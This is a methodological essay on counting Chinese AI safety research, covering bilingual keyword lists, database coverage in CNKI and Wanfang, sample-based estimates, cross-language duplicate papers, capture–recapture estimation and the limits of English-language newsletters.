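CSET built its AI keywords by searching for papers that used a few obvious terms and noting which other terms appeared in them. It kept the ones that usually appeared in relevant contexts. Schoeberl and colleagues explain that CSET did this separately in English and Chinese instead of translating one list into the other. This approach is worth copying because Chinese authors may use several terms where English has one. For example, "robustness" can be 鲁棒性, which imitates the sound of "robust", or 稳健性.

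The list itself is out of date. CSET compiled it in 2019 and 2020, and it doesn't include 大模型 ("large model"), the usual Chinese term for systems like DeepSeek's. It also covers AI in general, so a safety search needs more terms. A starting list might look like this:

| Subject | Chinese terms | English terms | How to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 人工智能, 机器学习, 深度学习, 大模型, 智能体 | artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, large model, agent | With a term from the next two rows |
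| General safety | 安全, 风险, 可信, 失控 | safety or security, risk, trustworthy, loss of control | With an AI term |
| Qualities of a model | 鲁棒性, 稳健性, 公平性, 可解释性, 幻觉 | robustness (two terms), fairness, explainability, hallucination | With an AI term |
| Attacks | 对抗样本, 投毒攻击, 提示注入 | adversarial example, poisoning attack, prompt injection | Alone |
| Alignment and bias | 价值对齐, 算法偏见, 算法歧视 | value alignment, algorithmic bias, algorithmic discrimination | Alone |

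Searching for the specific terms on their own helps find papers that mention neither 人工智能 nor 安全. Many papers about smart mines will still match. It is better to have human readers screen these than to exclude every paper containing 煤矿 ("coal mine"), since a study of how to fool a mine's image classifier would count as AI safety work.

The team should also search for the English terms, because East View says that most articles in CNKI's journal database have titles and abstracts in both Chinese and English. English searches may work less well in other databases. *Chinese journals* (Fung, 2008) found that Wanfang, another large Chinese database, put English abstracts only in each article's PDF, although it may have changed this since.

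### Which databases to search

CNKI's guide to its overseas platform lists journals, theses, conference proceedings, newspapers, yearbooks, patents and standards, which users can search together or separately. Separate searches are better because a combined total would mix research with news. The team would need library access and a licence to export thousands of records. It should save each query with its date and number of results, since CNKI has deleted entries before.

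Medical research suggests that searching CNKI alone isn't enough. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials*, took 891 Chinese drug trials from public registries and searched seven databases for articles about them. They found articles for 470 trials, 368 in English and 102 in Chinese. Of the 102 Chinese articles, CNKI had 66, Wanfang 101 and VIP 100, while the three English-language databases each had only 22 to 24. CNKI missed articles mainly because it lacked some or all of the contents of journals sponsored by the Chinese Medical Association, so its coverage of computer science could be much better.

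Jia and colleagues started from a registry, which let them list the trials before they knew which ones had led to articles. AI safety has no such registry, so the team can only start from published work.

### Labelling a random sample

Reading every search result would take too long, so the team can estimate the total from a random sample. In an invented example, the searches return 20,000 different articles, and the team draws 1,000 at random. Two people independently read each title and abstract. If they agree that 150 are about AI safety, the best estimate for all 20,000 is 3,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2,600 to 3,400. The team should also publish how often the two readers' initial judgments differed, before they discussed the difficult cases.

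The team then looks up the 150 safety papers in OpenAlex. If it finds 45, the coverage rate is 30%, give or take about seven percentage points. Repeating this with a random sample of other Chinese AI papers would directly test China's low safety share by showing whether OpenAlex misses safety papers more often than other AI papers.

Some safety papers won't match any search term. To estimate how many, the team could go back to the same computing journals and read a sample of the articles that the searches didn't return. If it read 1,000 of 50,000 such articles and found three safety papers, it would estimate that the searches missed about 150. Because that estimate would rest on only three papers, the real number could be anywhere from about 30 to 440.

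Recording whether each paper reports a success or a failure would also help. Among the trials that Jia and colleagues studied, 85% of those with positive results appeared in English, compared with 62% of those with negative results. If safety research follows the same pattern, studies of defences that didn't work would be especially likely to appear only in Chinese.

### Do Chinese papers still need keywords?

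Schoeberl and colleagues recommend using a trained classifier on English text and keywords on Chinese text. Their classifier found 81% of papers from leading AI conferences, compared with 50% for keywords, but it worked only on English. They acknowledged that their advice favours performance over consistency. A difference between the English and Chinese totals could therefore come partly from the different methods.

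Current language models read both Chinese and English, so one model can apply the same written definition to every paper. The Emerging Technology Observatory's method for finding papers about large language models would be easy to adapt. The observatory says it first asks a model to summarise each paper in one sentence, then asks it to classify the paper from that summary. This method needs far fewer hand-labelled examples than training a classifier and avoids translating every abstract.

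The split is therefore no longer needed to decide what a paper is about. Keywords are still useful for finding papers, because CNKI's customers normally have to search for records before they can run a model on them. The team should also test the model separately on hand-labelled Chinese and English papers. A model could classify 90% of the English papers correctly and still confuse network security with AI safety whenever a paper uses the word *anquan*.

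### A register for reports and standards

The team should list government reports separately. For each one, it could record the issuing body, the Chinese title, the date, the version and where it found the document, and save a copy. It should also note whether the document contains new test results, how many models it covers and whether it names them. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* mentions a database of China's AI governance documents, which would be a good place to start.

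A register of institutions should identify them by their Chinese names, because English translations vary and one organisation could be listed twice. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that two websites used the same Chinese name for the China AI Safety and Development Association but translated it differently.

The final results should give separate totals for journal articles, conference papers, preprints, theses, standards and test reports, because CNKI's many theses would distort a combined total. A draft standard and its final version should count as one document, and so should a report and its official translation.

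### The same research in two languages

Papers can also appear in both languages, usually without notice to the reader. *An Empirical Analysis of Overlap Publication* (Tucker, Chang and colleagues, 2011) searched CNKI for Chinese versions of 100 randomly sampled English medical papers from Chinese institutions. Nineteen overlapped substantially with Chinese papers, and five were identical or nearly so. The two versions typically came out about a year and a half apart. The later paper cited the earlier one in only three of 35 overlapping pairs.

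ETO's software could easily miss such pairs. It first removes accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It then merges two records if they share at least two of the following: title, abstract, references and DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication). One of these is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. It also merges records from the same year if their combined titles and abstracts are almost identical.

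Suppose a team publishes a paper in Chinese in 2022 and an English version in another journal in 2023, with a different DOI. If the team also rewords the title and abstract and changes some references, only the authors' surnames match, so ETO counts two articles. If the team keeps the same English title, ETO merges the records, provided both sources spell the surnames the same way.

To find research published in both languages, software could suggest pairs of papers with similar content and the same romanised author names, and a person could then compare the full texts. If 19% of 1,000 English papers each had one Chinese version among 1,000 Chinese papers, the 2,000 papers would represent 1,810 separate pieces of research. Either number can be useful if the team says whether it is counting publications or pieces of research. The 19% comes from medical papers published in 2000–2009, so the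 rate for AI could be quite different.

Publishers discourage duplicate papers. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, tells Chinese authors in a guide that they may publish a translation only if they identify the original paper and get its publisher's approval in advance. Authors who don't want to ask permission have to publish in only one language.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Even several databases together will miss some papers. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals, estimates how many from the overlap between two lists. *No one data source captures all* uses it to estimate how many maternal deaths went unrecorded in an Indonesian province. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ items, and m items are on both, the estimated total is

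N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In an invented example, one list has 400 Chinese safety papers, another has 300, and 120 are on both. The first list contains 40% of the papers on the second. If it also contains 40% of all the papers that exist, the total is 400 ÷ 0.4, or 1,000. The two lists together have 580 different papers, so both would have missed the other 420.

Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, used this method on two search engines. They chose 150 papers and collected the papers that cited them. Microsoft Academic Search had about 42% of the citing papers that Google Scholar found. Microsoft had about 48 million English documents, which implied that at least 114 million were on the web. They called this a lower bound because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate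 too small.

The formula overestimates the total if being on one list makes a paper less likely to be on the other. Suppose Chinese authors write 1,000 safety papers, of which 600 appear only in English, 350 only in Chinese and 50 in both languages. A complete English list would have 650 papers and a complete Chinese list would have 400. The formula gives 650 × 400 ÷ 50, or 5,200, although the two lists together already include all 1,000 papers.

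Real data produce a similar error. *Assessment of Duplicate Publication of Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examined the same 470 drug trials and found 53 duplicate articles in a different language from the main article. If each duplicate came from a different trial, 388 trials had an article in English, 135 had one in Chinese, and 53 had both. The formula then gives about 990 published trials, which is more than twice the 470 found and more than the 891 in the original sample. Jia and colleagues left out translations that properly cited the original, and counting those would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

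A third list can help, because statistical models can then allow for some of the dependence between lists. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* uses this approach. The estimate still depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a case in which one model estimated that a literature review had missed 82 articles and another estimated 127.

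A simpler solution is to estimate each language separately. CNKI had 66 of the Chinese articles on drug trials, Wanfang had 101, and 65 or 66 were in both. The formula gives a total of 101 to 103, and the researchers had found 102. The estimate is this close because Wanfang was almost complete. For AI safety, the team could estimate the Chinese-language total from Chinese databases, add the English-language total and subtract the pairs it had identified by hand.

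Capture–recapture can't estimate how much work was never released. It assumes that every item had some chance of being on each list, and a test report that never leaves a company can't be on either.

### What translators and newsletters select

Several projects already cover Chinese AI safety in English, and their archives can help the team find documents, but none tries to list everything.

CSET translates whole documents, such as policies, standards and funding notices. This lets readers check the wording, but a translation of a draft can differ from the final text. CSET's translated titles can also differ from the official English ones. It called TC260's test requirements for chatbots *Basic Safety Requirements*, but the official title uses "Security" instead of "Safety".

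DigiChina, based at Stanford University, explains Chinese technology policy. Its article on the China AI Safety and Development Association helps readers understand who belongs to the group and what *anquan* means in the group's name, but doesn't count the members' research.

ChinAI lets readers vote on what to translate, so its choices partly reflect what those readers find interesting. It comes out weekly only "sometimes" and often covers only part of a long report. Without it, though, few English speakers would know about CAICT's coding tests.

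Concordia AI covers both papers and policy, but the number of items in its newsletter is a poor measure of activity because it comes out irregularly. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) was late and covered three months, while four issues came out in September and October 2026. Concordia also works with some of the organisations it covers, including TC260 and DeepSeek, which gives it better access but may make it harder to criticise them.

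The China AI Bulletin is a fortnightly newsletter from the Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit. According to *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, it will cover government filings, standards, company releases and technical safety papers. The editors choose items that matter for international coordination and competition, so a routine paper on image classifiers is unlikely to appear.

These projects are most useful for checking the register. If they mentioned 40 Chinese safety reports in a year and the register had 34 of them, the register would cover 85% of the reports that attracted attention. Its coverage of obscure reports would probably be lower. Combining the newsletters in a capture–recapture estimate would be less useful, because they all tend to cover prominent documents and their editors sometimes find these through each other's newsletters.

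### Interviews and disclosure audits

To learn about unpublished work, the team would have to ask the people who did it. It could ask researchers about the last ten safety projects and the last ten capability projects their group finished, including whether the group published each one, in which language, and how long that took. The team could then directly compare safety and capability work.

Interviews wouldn't give a representative picture, since people in open organisations are more likely to agree to them. Former employees might speak more freely, but their information could be old. Chinese secrecy rules could also put interviewees at risk, so questions should be about numbers and dates, not findings. The team should ask staff at American companies the same questions.

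Disclosure audits can cover companies that refuse interviews. A repeat of SemiAnalysis's review could add capability results, Chinese-language pages and American models. Auditors could also read what companies write for investors. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* highlights the stock market filings of Z.ai and MiniMax as a new source on how the two companies discuss safety. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors, which makes these filings more credible than advertisements. But lawyers write them to warn of possible losses, and a company can describe a risk at length without saying whether it has tested for it.
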